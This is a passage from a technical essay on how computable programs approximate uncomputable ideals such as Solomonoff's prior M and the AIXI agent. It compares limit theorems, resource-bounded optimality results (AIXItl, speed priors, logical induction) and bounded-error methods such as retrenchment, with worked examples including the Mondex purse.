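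Distinguishing a buffer of size n from the unbounded buffer takes 2n + 2 operations after initialisation, so the distance between them is 2^(−(2n+3)). For n = 256, the distance is 2^(−515). The distance tends to 0 as n grows, so the chain of buffers converges to the unbounded buffer.

Their bounded adder, which has no result for sums of n or more, does not converge under this metric. For any n, a tester can initialise the adder, add a sufficiently large number, and read the result. That takes three operations, so the distance from the ideal adder is 2^(−3) for every n, even though each adder in the chain refines the one before it.

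Boiten and Derrick's second metric is the proportion of inputs and outputs for which an operation goes wrong, within the range of numbers that a real machine can represent. For a simplified adder whose result depends only on the input, this distance does fall to 0. But the buffer no longer converges. Its distance from the ideal is 1 for every n, because whether an insertion goes wrong depends on how full the buffer is, not on the item inserted. Their third metric adds up the probabilities of all operation sequences that would expose a difference. They consider worst-case measures like the first useful for safety analysis, and probabilities a better guide where rare sequences matter little.

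A claim that code approximates an ideal in the limit is incomplete until the developer names the metric. Boiten and Derrick regard the choice of metric as a practical one that depends on the application, and I/O errors that would ruin one system may be harmless in another.

### Refining each element can destroy the limit

Boiten and Derrick prove that a converging chain may no longer converge after the developer refines every element. Their counterexample starts with an operation that increases a number x by a free choice of 0, 1 or 2. The chain repeats this operation forever, so it converges. The developer then refines the even-numbered elements to always add 2 and the odd-numbered ones to always add 0. Each element is a correct refinement of the original, but the new chain alternates between two behaviours and has no limit under the program-length metric. To avoid this, the developer must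 settle free choices the same way in every element and, under this metric, must also avoid adding results where the specification required none.

The same thing can happen with AIXI when two actions tie and a program keeps switching between them. S allows both actions, so every choice is correct, but the sequence of choices has no limit.

This matters less to someone who only wants allowed actions. Under the recursive value, the estimates converge to the true values, so after any given history the estimates for inferior actions end up below those for the best ones. From then on the program picks only actions in S(h), though it may keep switching among tied actions. A chain of programs can therefore come to satisfy the exact specification after each history without settling on any one policy. A developer who needs a single limit policy, perhaps to prove something about that policy, can use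 the margin described earlier but has to accept ε-optimality.

### AIXI as a chain

In the chain for ε-optimal AIXI with the recursive value, the program at stage k, π_k, searches AIXI's tree of actions and percepts to a depth of k steps. It uses the lower estimate of ξ that k steps of computation provide, and divides by its current estimate of ξ's probability for the history so far. It keeps the choice from the previous stage unless another action is ahead by the margin. Each π_k is an ordinary program that always returns an action, and Leike and Hutter's results guarantee a chain of this sort whose limit is an ε-optimal policy.

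π_k differs from the limit because it ignores rewards more than k steps ahead and because some hypotheses have not yet contributed their full probability to its estimate of ξ. If the discount is computable, the developer can bound the error from ignoring later rewards with the same arithmetic as for a known environment, but no program can bound the missing probability.

The chain does converge under the program-length metric. There are only finitely many histories of up to n steps, and after each one the choice eventually stops changing as k grows. So from some stage on, π_k agrees with the limit policy on all of these histories, and no interaction of n steps can distinguish the two. Since n is arbitrary, the distance between them tends to 0, as it does for the buffer.

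The difference is in whether the rate of convergence can be computed. An engineer who wants a buffer within 2^(−515) of the ideal can solve for n and get 256. Suppose a developer had a similar formula for AIXI, a computable bound on the distance between π_k and the limit that tends to 0. To act after a history of n steps, a program could search for a k whose bound is small enough to guarantee that π_k agrees with the limit on histories of that length, and then do whatever π_k does. That program would compute the limit policy, so no such formula exists on the universal machines where no ε-optimal policy is computable.

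Every deployed program stops at some stage k of this chain. The developer either fixes k or chooses a computable rule that sets it from the history. The limit theorem places no constraint on the policy at that stage. Replacing the first 10^12 policies in the chain with one that always takes the same action would leave the limit unchanged, so a proof of convergence can't show that the policy at stage one million is any good.

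In the environment from Leike and Hutter's undecidability proof, after n − 1 ones and a zero, action β is right if program n halts, and α is right if it runs forever. Suppose program n halts after 10^9 steps. A straightforward approximation that stops after 10^6 steps has not yet found the reward for β, so it chooses α. That choice loses at least 1/8 of the greatest possible value, by the ideal agent's calculation. Running the approximation for 10^10 steps corrects the mistake after this history, but other programs halt only after 10^10 steps, and the longer approximation gets those wrong.

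### What defenders claim for a limit result

Leike and Hutter want an ideal that can guide practical research, and on this view a limit result provides a consistent target and a direction of improvement. They do not claim that convergence guarantees the quality of any particular program. Researchers who agree on the universal machine and the definition of value are approximating the same ideal, and with enough computation their approximations will reach it after any given history. Some ideals, such as infinite-horizon iterative AIXI on certain machines, cannot be approximated this way. The same standard led Leike and Hutter to construct a limit-computable version of BayesExp, an agent that adds deliberate exploration to AIXI so that its value, averaged over time, converges to the optimum.

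Both claimed benefits need qualifying. More running time reliably improves predictions only in the long run. In the example with two programs, a user who raised the running time from 5 steps to 500 million would get a worse prediction and have no way of noticing.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises an objection to the consistency of the target. To the complaint that M depends on the choice of universal machine, defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. To the complaint that M is not computable, they reply that computable approximations exist. The paper argues that these replies do not work together, because different computable approximations do not always converge with one another. Two teams could each approximate M on their own machine and disagree indefinitely on the same data, even though the two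 ideals would have come to agree. This is unsurprising given the diagonal argument. Each team's program has computable sequences that it never learns, and there is no reason for the other team's program to fail on the same ones.

The objection is strong against anyone who cites the agreement between ideals as evidence about their programs. It is weaker against a group that has chosen one machine and wants only a common standard, because that standard is the limit, which is unique.

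Another response is to start from an agent whose beliefs are already computable. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) argue that computable probability theory is the right framework for realistic Bayesian reasoners. They had shown earlier that such agents are guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly the algorithmically random data streams, meaning those that are typical in a sense algorithms can specify. They use this result to defend convergence theorems against sceptics. A program can compute these agents' probabilities to any desired accuracy, so the theorems apply to agents that running code can approximate with a known error. However, these agents are not universal, because Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor.

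An engineer can still rely on Buf_n after the compromise, up to its known capacity, because that guarantee is a theorem about each element of the chain rather than about the limit. A comparable theorem for an approximation of M or AIXI would have to state what the program achieves within the budget k.

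## Resource-indexed approximation

A theorem about a program with a fixed budget needs a comparison that takes the budget into account. One can ask which rivals within a stated budget could beat the program, or which tests within a stated budget could expose a fault in it, instead of how near it is to the ideal. The budget may limit running time, program length or proof length. The strongest theorems of this kind apply to the program that actually runs, whereas limit theorems never do. But a program can be the best in its class and still be far from M or AIXI.

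Running time has to be considered separately from computability because even a computable ideal can take too long to run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. An ideal agent that knows the distances gives the right answer immediately because its definition includes a complete search. With 20 towns, that search covers about 6 × 10^16 round trips. Hutter calls this solution unacceptable in terms of performance, and adds that replacing AIXI with a computable version contributes nothing to such problems until one specifies how long the computation takes.

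### AIXItl

AIXItl is Hutter's version of AIXI with a budget. The limit t applies to running time per cycle (one action and one percept), and the limit l to program length. A third number, here l_P, limits the length of proofs. AIXItl runs many candidate programs, each of which outputs an action and a claim. The claim is a number that states how much value the program will achieve from now on if it stays in control. The procedure is as follows:

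1. Before the first cycle, go through all strings of up to l_P bits. Keep those that are valid proofs, in a fixed formal theory, that some program never overstates its own value under ξ, whatever the history.
2. Of the programs covered by these proofs, discard any longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program on the history for t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to 0.
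4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the percept, and return to step 3.

Without the proofs, a program that always output the maximum estimate of its own value would control every action. A proof has to show only that a program's estimates are never too high, not that the program performs well.

There are about 2^l programs of up to l bits, so a cycle takes about t × 2^l steps. For l = 60 and t = 10^6, that is about 10^24 steps. A computer that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 13 days to choose each action, even though 60 bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. The search for proofs runs once, at the start, and the number of steps it takes grows roughly as 2^(l_P). A proof about a program normally has to describe the program, so l_P must be larger than l, and this search usually takes far more steps than any one cycle.

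Hutter's optimality theorem for AIXItl covers programs of at most l bits that answer within t steps in every cycle and have a proof of at most l_P bits that they never overstate their value. It ranks one program at least as high as another if the first claims at least as much value as the second after every history. AIXItl ranks at least as high as every program in this class because it always adopts the highest claim. A program that acts brilliantly but can't justify a high claim in time has no influence on AIXItl's actions. The theorem is thus narrower than Hutter's description of AIXItl as superior to any other algorithm with the same limits on time and length.

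The theorem compares the values that programs claim, so AIXItl can still achieve less value than a program in its class. Suppose all reward comes at the end, and program p has a two-step plan that earns 0.8. In the first cycle p claims 0.8, and AIXItl follows it. In the second cycle p claims only 0.2, which is allowed because claims may be too low. Program q correctly claims 0.3, so AIXItl switches to q and earns 0.3, whereas p alone would have earned 0.8. The theorem still holds because AIXItl followed the highest claim in both cycles.

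It would help to require proof that each program, with the time limit built in, never claims more than the expected sum of its next reward and its own next claim. Switching to a program with a higher claim would then do no damage, and AIXItl's expected reward would be at least its current claim. That reward may still be less than p's true value if p claims too little from the start.

### Making the hypotheses easier

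*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) instead describes AIXItl as a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs that model the environment. Katayama claims that his variants are more powerful than this version, not than the proof-based agent above.

Katayama replaces the Turing machines in AIXI's hypothesis class with programs of any length in a language where every program terminates, such as a typed lambda calculus. Such a language can simulate a Turing machine with any chosen timeout, so his class includes everything that the time- and length-limited version of AIXI can model. He proves that, for an agent that looks a finite number of steps ahead, a program can compute the value of each action to any desired accuracy.

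Ties remain a problem because comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama removes them by changing each hypothesis's weight by a tiny random amount, at most one part in 2^64 in his suggested setting. With probability 1, a program can then compute the best action exactly. If a deadline arrives before the computation finishes, the agent can choose at random among the actions still tied at the accuracy it has reached.

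In refinement terms, Katayama has written a new specification that a program can meet. The agent it specifies is not universal in AIXI's sense, because it leaves out environments that no program in the chosen language can express. Katayama thinks the loss is small, since it is unreasonable to expect the world to finish an arbitrarily long computation within one interaction step. His theorems set no useful limit on the time per action.

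Speed priors make a similar change to M, but keep all programs and give slow ones less weight. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original version, S_Fast, in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant,

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

where the sum covers the programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the time p takes to do so. They also showed that S_Fast equals the same sum with 2^(−2|p|) in place of 2^(−|p|), up to a constant factor. Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time costs as much as adding one bit to its length. Under S_Fast, an extra bit costs as much as quadrupling the running time. The three priors can therefore rank the same two programs differently:

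| Prior | Weight of a 10-bit program that takes 2^20 steps | Weight of a 20-bit program that takes 2^5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| M | 2^(−10) | 2^(−20) |
| S_Kt | 2^(−30) | 2^(−25) |
| S_Fast (up to a constant) | 2^(−40) | 2^(−45) |

Speed priors have a stopping rule, which M lacks. Schmidhuber's algorithm works in phases, and phase i runs each program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps. Filan and colleagues show that after k phases, the contributions still missing from S_Fast add up to at most 2^(−k), and those missing from S_Kt to at most 2/(k + 1). A user can stop once this remainder is a small enough fraction of the total found so far.

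The worst-case bounds on the wait are exponential in the length of the string for S_Fast and doubly exponential for S_Kt. For a 50-bit string, the bound for S_Fast is roughly 100 phases, or more than 10^32 steps. The bound for S_Kt is more than 2^50 phases, each about twice as long as the one before.

In return, S_Kt guarantees a bound on prediction loss. Suppose the data come from a distribution whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can calculate to within a constant factor, and let L be the expected loss after n steps of a predictor that uses the true distribution. Filan and colleagues prove that prediction with S_Kt has an expected loss of at most L + 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows no faster than log n. S_Kt therefore makes at most a logarithmic number of errors on a deterministic sequence that a polynomial-time program prints. S_Fast has the same guarantee for deterministic sequences,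 but whether it predicts random ones well is an open question.

No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior to within a small constant factor. If one could approximate S_Kt this closely, Putnam's construction would yield a polynomial-time sequence on which the approximation is wrong every time, contradicting the theorem, which allows it only logarithmically many errors. Filan and colleagues observe that M and the speed priors each succeed on a class of sequences, and for that reason none of them belongs to the class it predicts.

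A developer can also fix a polynomial limit in advance. Filan and colleagues cite a 1989 construction by Vladimir Vovk that runs in polynomial time and predicts every source within such a limit. It can fail on sources that need a larger polynomial, so the developer has to guess the right limit.

### Rivals on the same machine

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian abandon the unlimited ideal in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They fix a machine, a class of environments and a measure of success. A program is bounded optimal if no other program the machine can run has a higher expected score. Thinking time counts, so a chess program that finds the best move after its clock runs out still loses. A machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs, so a best one always exists, though finding it may be very hard.

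Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker notion, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program has this property if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as any rival does on the original machine once the environments are complex enough. They prove that one program can have this property for every deadline. It runs versions of itself designed for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, and keeps the latest answer. If the deadline turns out to be 100 seconds, a machine four times faster gives the program the equivalent of 400 seconds. The runs up to 128 seconds take 255 seconds in total, so the program has time to finish a version designed for a deadline longer than 100 seconds.

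In *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016), Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel apply a similar idea to questions that have definite answers but are too hard to solve. The task is to estimate f(x) when x comes from a known distribution. An estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time estimator has a mean squared error lower by more than a small amount ε, which shrinks as the problems grow. They prove that such estimators exist for some classes of problem.

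For example, let x be the product of two large random primes, and let f(x) be 1 if the smaller prime ends in 3 and 0 otherwise. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often. If no fast program can extract any useful hint from x, an optimal estimator answers about 1/4. Its mean squared error is 1/4 × (3/4)² + 3/4 × (1/4)² = 3/16. The ideal answer has no error, so an optimal estimator can still be far from the ideal.

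The answers of any two optimal estimators for the same problem must be close on average, even if the estimators use completely different methods. If P and Q are both optimal, their average (P + Q)/2 also runs in polynomial time, and its mean squared error is the average of theirs minus a quarter of the mean of (P − Q)². The average's error can't be more than ε below P's, and Q's error is at most ε above P's, so the mean of (P − Q)² is at most 6ε.

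### Traders who cannot profit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if, given what has been proved so far, its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit.

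Suppose the statement for day n is that the 10^n-th decimal digit of π is a 7, and the price is always 0.05. If a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader that keeps buying gains about 0.05 per share on average. If it sensibly limits how much it risks at once, it can gain without bound, so a logical inductor can't keep the price at 0.05.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any program that lists theorems. Each day, their algorithm limits the losses of a growing list of traders and combines them into one large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can make almost no profit, however the open questions turn out. Such prices exist because traders must respond continuously to prices. The algorithm avoids the diagonal argument by doing more computation than the traders it protects against.

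The theorem still concerns the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so the criterion does not constrain the prices on any particular day. They also prove that, for statements about an unknown bit sequence, the limiting prices are at least a fixed positive multiple of M's probabilities. The limit is as broad as M in this sense, but the prices on any given day are computable.

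### What an efficient test can detect

Cryptographers compare a system with the ideal itself. They call two systems computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has nearly the same chance of outputting yes on both. The difference must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/k^c for every constant c as the security parameter k (the key length, for example) grows.

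A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret seed into a long string. With a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, it can produce at most 2^256 of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings. A test with unlimited time could tell the output from true randomness almost perfectly by trying every seed, but if the generator is secure, no efficient test can tell them apart reliably.

This relation transfers guarantees. Encrypting a message with a truly random string of the same length, used only once, reveals nothing about its content. If an efficient attacker could learn something when the sender uses the generator instead, running that attacker would be an efficient test that separates the generator from true randomness, which contradicts the generator's security. So the guarantee carries over with at most a negligible loss. (Public random functions behave differently, as the discussion of safety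 properties explains.) This is the closest of the resource-indexed relations to exact refinement, because it comes with a rule for carrying proofs from the ideal to the code.

If secure generators exist, however, no efficient predictor is indistinguishable from M. A test that tells them apart picks a random seed, generates a million bits, and reveals them to the predictor one at a time. Suppose a program containing the generator and the seed is 5,000 bits long. By the same calculation as for Putnam's sequence, M gives the next bit a probability of at least 0.9 at all but about 33,000 of the million steps. An efficient predictor does hardly better than a coin flip, because otherwise it would break the generator. The cryptographer's transfer rule therefore can't be used to carry M's guarantees over to efficient code.

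### Neth's dilemma

The exact versions of M for different universal machines come to agree because one machine can simulate another after reading a fixed prefix. If the prefix is 1,000 bits long, the first machine's mixture gives every string at least 2^(−1000) times the probability that the second machine's mixture gives it. Leike therefore notes that the choice of machine changes the bound on prediction regret only by a constant. After the mixtures are rescaled into probability measures, a classical theorem implies that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to 0, with probability 1 under either measure.

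Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that this defence does not cover computable approximations. He requires only that the method of approximation produce a computable probability measure. The measure must be computable so that someone can use it, and it must obey the probability axioms so that its user does not accept bets that jointly guarantee a loss.

By Putnam's argument, every such measure gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, but a different approximation may give that sequence positive probability. In Neth's example, one measure treats every bit as a fair coin flip, so it gives probability 0 to the infinite sequence of zeros, while another gives that sequence probability 1. If every bit observed is a zero, their probabilities for the next bit always differ by 1/2. Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which says that if one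 measure gives positive probability to an event to which another gives probability 0, the first must also give positive probability to the two approaching maximal disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

The disagreement can arise from using different universal machines or from applying different methods to the same machine, so settling on a natural machine would not be enough to prevent it. One could admit only approximations that rule out the same events, but they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, which Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid.

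A referee suggested to Neth that the approximations are only tools for reporting an agent's real probabilities, which are given by the exact prior. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem if an agent could hold an uncomputable prior. He doubts that one could, because any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. Sterkenburg agrees that the approximations need not converge. He adds that any argument for preferring one of them looks like an argument for a particular inductive bias, and recommends studying the biases of learning methods directly. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, would change the standard, because he holds that a norm no computable agent can satisfy does not bind real agents. His standard still ignores limits on time and memory.

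Neth's definition of an approximation is broad enough to include the fair-coin measure, which never learns anything. His argument shows that convergence is not guaranteed, but not that two careful approximations will disagree on the data people actually encounter. The theorem about S_Kt provides a partial reply. If two universal machines can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown, and the data come from a distribution that meets the theorem's conditions, then for each machine's S_Kt prior, the expected total of the squared differences between its predictions and the true probabilities grows at most logarithmically. The average squared difference between the two priors' predictions therefore tends to 0. The effect of the choice of machine again disappears in the long run, but only for data from sources that a fast program can describe. Neth says any remedy must make this kind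 of assumption.

### Distance from the ideal

None of these theorems bounds the distance to M or AIXI in general. In the earlier case from Leike and Hutter's awkward environment, program n halts after 10^9 steps. If AIXItl has t = 10^6 and no program within its limits can establish sooner that program n halts, no program can justify a high claim for β. AIXItl may then choose α and lose as much as the approximation that stopped too early, even though it followed the highest claim that any program in its class could justify.

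A larger budget might fix this case. But Leike and Hutter show that on some machines no ε-optimal policy is computable. On those machines, no computable rule can choose a large enough budget for every history, just as none can determine when to stop approximating AIXI.

An agent that is unbeaten within a class also need not share any other property of the ideal agent. AIXItl takes the action chosen by whichever program claims the highest value, even if AIXI would never take that action.

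## Bounded-error refinement

In bounded-error refinement, a developer keeps the ideal agent as the standard and states how far the program may depart from it. The stated limit usually includes a number, such as 0.01, whose meaning depends on what the developer measured and how.

### Three choices behind an error bound

The developer has to choose what to measure (predictions, value or actions), which histories to include, and whether to report the worst case or an average.

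Suppose a program copies an ideal predictor except after one string of 20 bits, where the ideal predictor assigns probability almost 1 to the next bit being 1 and the program assigns it probability 0. The program's worst-case prediction error is almost 1. If the bits come from a fair coin, its average error after 20 bits is about one in a million. Over histories shorter than 20 bits, its error is 0. If an agent uses the prediction only to choose between two actions that are worth the same whichever bit comes next, the error does not reduce the value the agent gets.

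Boiten and Derrick compare an operation that always answers yes with one that answers yes to every input except N. Under their program-length metric, the two are 1/4 apart however rarely N comes up, because initialising the operation and calling it once with N exposes the difference. Averaging, by contrast, can hide a difference. For their probability-based distance, Boiten and Derrick require that if two specifications differ, some sequence of operations that exposes the difference has a positive probability. Otherwise, two different specifications could be at distance 0. Likewise, if a developer averages an agent's errors over histories that never include a fire, the agent's behaviour in a fire won't affect the average.

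### Predictions on data from a known class

For any fixed error below 1/2, every computable predictor differs from M by more than that error on some history. A useful bound on predictions must therefore exclude some histories or average over histories, and the usual bound does both.

Take a list of probability distributions ν_1, ν_2, ... that a single program can calculate, and give them computable positive weights that add up to 1. Their mixture is

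B(x) = Σ w_i · ν_i(x).

B is computable, because a program can add terms until the remaining weights are too small to matter. If the data come from a listed distribution μ with weight 2^(−b), the earlier regret bound for mixtures implies that B's total loss never exceeds μ's by more than b bits.

Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on how far B's predictions are from μ's. If μ assigns probability p to the next bit being 1 and B assigns q, then B's expected extra loss at that step is at least (2/ln 2)(p − q)² bits. The expected total of (p − q)² over all steps is therefore at most (ln 2)/2 · b, or about 0.35b.

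The same argument works for M. M(x) is at least 2^(−c) · μ(x), where c is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ, so the expected total for M is at most about 0.35c. The probability M assigns to silent programs does not weaken the bound, because it only adds to M's loss.

To compare M with B, write m for M's probability of a 1. By the triangle inequality, |m − q| is at most |m − p| + |p − q|, and squaring gives

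(m − q)² ≤ 2(m − p)² + 2(p − q)².

The expected sum of squared differences between M and B is therefore at most (b + c) · ln 2, or about 0.69(b + c).

For example, let the list contain 1,024 distributions with equal weights, so that b = 10, and let c = 1,000. The expected total is at most 3.5 for B against the truth, 347 for M against the truth, and 700 for M against B. The expected number of steps at which M and B differ by 0.1 or more is then at most 70,000. Because the totals are finite, both predictors converge to μ's probabilities with probability 1, and hence to each other. The bound does not limit when these steps occur, and it is an average over the data μ might produce, so a particular sequence could have more of them. The chance of more than 7 million is at most 1%.

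B's bound is about a hundred times smaller than M's, because B has far fewer hypotheses to rule out. A developer who is confident that the list contains the true source can therefore rely on B's bound and ignore M. The comparison with M is useful only to someone who wants to apply a theorem about M to B.

The bound fails if the source is not on the list. Suppose the 1,024 distributions are coins with biases spaced evenly between 0 and 1, and the data alternate (010101...). B's prediction stays near 1/2, while M's probability for the correct next bit tends to 1. The total of squared differences therefore grows without bound, by about 1/4 per step.

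The error is smaller when the true source is unlisted but close to a listed distribution. If some listed distribution with weight 2^(−b) has an expected loss at most d bits per step greater than the true source's, then B's expected total squared error after n steps is at most 0.35(b + nd). The average squared error per step eventually falls to about 0.35d or less.

For an agent, the argument covers only percepts that follow the actions it takes. If an agent never opens a door, ξ and a computable mixture of environments may always differ in their predictions of what is behind it. This difference can affect whether opening the door looks worthwhile, so two agents may agree on everything they observe and still choose differently.

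### From prediction errors to errors in value

Let P and Q be two distributions over the percepts of the next several steps, under the same policy. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If this distance is at most δ, the expected values of any reward R between 0 and 1 under P and Q differ by at most δ. This is because the expected value of R is the average, over thresholds r from 0 to 1, of the probability that R exceeds r, and P and Q differ on that probability by at most δ at each threshold.

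If this holds for every policy, an agent that picks the best policy according to Q loses at most 2δ according to P, because the value under Q may be up to δ too high for the chosen policy and up to δ too low for the policy that is best under P. With δ = 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.04.

If two predictors differ by at most δ in total variation on the next percept after every history, their distributions over the next k percepts differ by at most kδ. With geometric discounting at rate γ, the reward k steps ahead has weight (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) in the normalised value. A policy's values under the two predictors therefore differ by at most the weighted sum of the errors kδ, which is δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a prediction error of 0.0001 per step changes the value by at most 0.01.

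### Small losses at every step

Errors in choosing actions compound at the same rate, which is why a policy that stays inside S_ε may lose as much as ε/(1 − γ). Suppose a policy π takes an action in S_ε after every history, and let D be its largest shortfall, V*(h) − V^π(h), over all histories h. If π takes action a after h, the shortfall there has two parts:

V*(h) − V^π(h) = [V*(h) − V*(ha)] + [V*(ha) − V^π(h)].

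The first part is at most ε, because a is in S_ε(h). In the second part, both terms assume that the agent takes a now, so they include the same immediate reward. They differ only from the next step on, when the shortfall is at most D and the discount reduces it by a factor γ. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives

D ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the policy may lose 0.1 of a possible 1. A policy that always takes a reward of 0.9 when 1 is available does lose this much, losing 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 each time. To keep the total loss to 0.001, the developer would need ε = 0.00001.

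For AIXI, this is a loss in expected value under ξ, which averages over all environments. A policy could match AIXI in every environment but one, where it earns 0 and AIXI earns 1. If that environment has a weight below 0.1, the policy still loses less than 0.1 under ξ. At most ten environments can start with a weight of 0.1 or more, because the weights add up to at most 1.

A bound that holds after every history is more useful, because evidence can raise the weight of the true environment. Suppose that weight has reached 0.9. A policy that loses at most 0.1 under ξ from then on can do at most about 0.22 worse than AIXI in the true environment. The other environments have a combined weight of 0.1, so doing better than AIXI in them can offset at most 0.1 of the policy's weighted loss in the true environment. That weighted loss is therefore at most 0.2, and dividing it by 0.9 gives about 0.22.

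A tight bound on value does not rule out any particular action, including a hazardous one, as the discussion of safety properties explains. A bound on actions would be stronger. If a program's choice differs from the ideal agent's with probability at most δ at each step, the probability of any event within m steps differs between the two by at most mδ. With δ at one in a million, a disaster within 10,000 steps would be at most 1 percentage point more likely than under the ideal agent.

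No program can meet such a bound for AIXI after every history. Suppose there are two actions, and a randomised program acts outside S(h) with probability at most δ, for some δ below 1/2. One of the actions has probability at least 1/2, which is greater than δ, so that action must be in S(h). A deterministic program could estimate the two probabilities and take an action whose probability is greater than δ. It would then refine S exactly, which the diagonal argument for AIXI rules out.

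### Retrenchment

Software engineers often know exactly where their code will depart from its specification. Retrenchment is a method for recording such departures within a formal proof. The developer writes a retrieve relation G(u, v), which relates each program state v to the specification states u it can represent. In a refinement proof, whenever G holds and the program takes a step, the specification must have a matching step after which G holds again.

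Banach and Poppleton's *Retrenchment* weakens this rule with two extra clauses for each operation, WITHIN and CONCEDES. If G(u, v) and WITHIN hold and the program steps from v to v′, then the specification must have a step from u to some u′ such that either G(u′, v′) or CONCEDES holds. WITHIN limits the states and inputs that the rule covers, and CONCEDES describes what may be true when the retrieve relation fails. The motive is finite arithmetic, since a specification that uses the natural numbers can always add 1 and a real machine cannot.

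An 8-bit counter shows how the clauses work. The specification's counter u can be any natural number, and the increment operation adds 1. The program's counter v holds numbers from 0 to 255. At 255 it stays where it is and outputs FULL. G(u, v) is the condition u = v. The developer can deal with the limit in either of two ways:

| | WITHIN | CONCEDES |
|---|---|---|
| leave the limit out | v < 255 | never |
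| describe the limit | always | v = v′ = 255, u′ = 256, and the output is FULL |

If the developer leaves the limit out, the counter behaves exactly like a refinement below 255, but the proof does not constrain what it does at 255, so a counter that erased the disk there would pass. If the developer describes the limit, the proof also covers the failed increment. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) describes the typical case as "like refinement except round the edges". It warns that what WITHIN excludes may matter as much as what it includes, so developers have to check the clauses against the application.

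After the failed increment, u is 256 and v is 255. G no longer holds, so the rule doesn't apply to the next step. Banach and colleagues work through this problem in a program that stores at most ten numbers, though its specification sets no limit. An eleventh insertion puts the program into an overflow state, and a reset then empties it. The specification still has eleven numbers stored and has no reset operation, so the two systems don't correspond again until one restarts the comparison from empty.

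In a refinement proof, induction extends the rule for single steps to runs of any length. This induction fails for retrenchment, so properties of the specification can't be carried over to the program in the usual way. The bound ε/(1 − γ) does cover whole runs, because the tolerance applies after every history, including those that already contain a mistake.

### The Mondex purse

In the late 1990s, a NatWest team produced the Mondex electronic purse, a smartcard for carrying and transferring money. Its developers proved by hand that a detailed model of the card refined an abstract model of its security properties. The project was the first to reach E6, the highest level of the ITSEC security standard. But the detailed model numbered transactions with unbounded natural numbers, and a real card can store numbers only up to some limit.

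In *Retrenching the Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues add a model with finite sequence numbers and relate it to the original by retrenchment. Below the sequence-number limit, both models behave the same. At the limit, the finite purse leaves its number unchanged and sends a message that it is blocked. The WITHIN clause excludes nothing, and the CONCEDES clause records the blocked message and the possible mismatch between the two purses' numbers.

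Banach and colleagues estimate whether a customer would ever see that message separately, because the proof does not show it. The purse raises its sequence number by a random amount averaging about 10, so that the numbers don't leak information to an attacker. A shopper who makes 100 transactions a day would use about 1,000 numbers daily, so a 16-bit limit would last about two months. They give about 4,000 years for a 32-bit limit, which is cautious, since 2^32 numbers at 1,000 a day would last nearly 12,000 years. They calculate that the randomness shifts the date when the numbers run out by only a week or two. An attacker could run transactions much faster than any shopper, but would only block their own card with their money still on it.

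This error bound combines a worst-case clause with an average over likely use. It works because the engineers know the card's capacity and how quickly people use it up.

Banach and colleagues also show that whether a finite purse has kept to the original model or conceded can be determined from its step alone, and they add a variable that lists the purses still in agreement. No program could keep such a list for approximations of M. If a program could always tell whether the current estimate was within 0.49 of M's prediction, another program could compute successive estimates and return the first one that passed. It would then be a computable predictor that stays within 0.49 of M on all histories, and none exists. A developer can write a WITHIN clause that limits a proof to histories where the approximation is accurate, but no program can check in general whether a history satisfies it.

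### Realisation

*Stepwise development from ideal specifications* (Smith, 2000) introduced realisation, a method for specifications that an implementation can only approximate. The developer changes the specification by a formal rule, which also gives the properties of the new version. *Incremental Development of Real-Time Requirements* (Smith and Fidge) applies the method to a lighting system for a university office. In the paper's main rule, the developer replaces a variable u with a new variable u₀ and adds a condition F that relates the two. The old specification now describes the ideal value u₀, and F limits how far the real value u may be from it. If the old specification had property P, the new one guarantees that some u₀ satisfies both P and F.

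In the office, the default light level must be above 14 lux for safety. Suppose an ideal specification guarantees more than 14 lux, but the real lamp may be off by up to 2. The rule then guarantees that the real level is within 2 lux of some ideal level above 14, so it must be above 12 lux, which is not enough. The developer learns this without repeating the original proof, and can fix the problem by raising the ideal threshold to 16.

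Another of Smith and Fidge's rules adds an assumption A about the inputs, changing property P to "if A, then P". The bound for the computable mixture B has this form, where A is the assumption that the data come from a distribution on the list.

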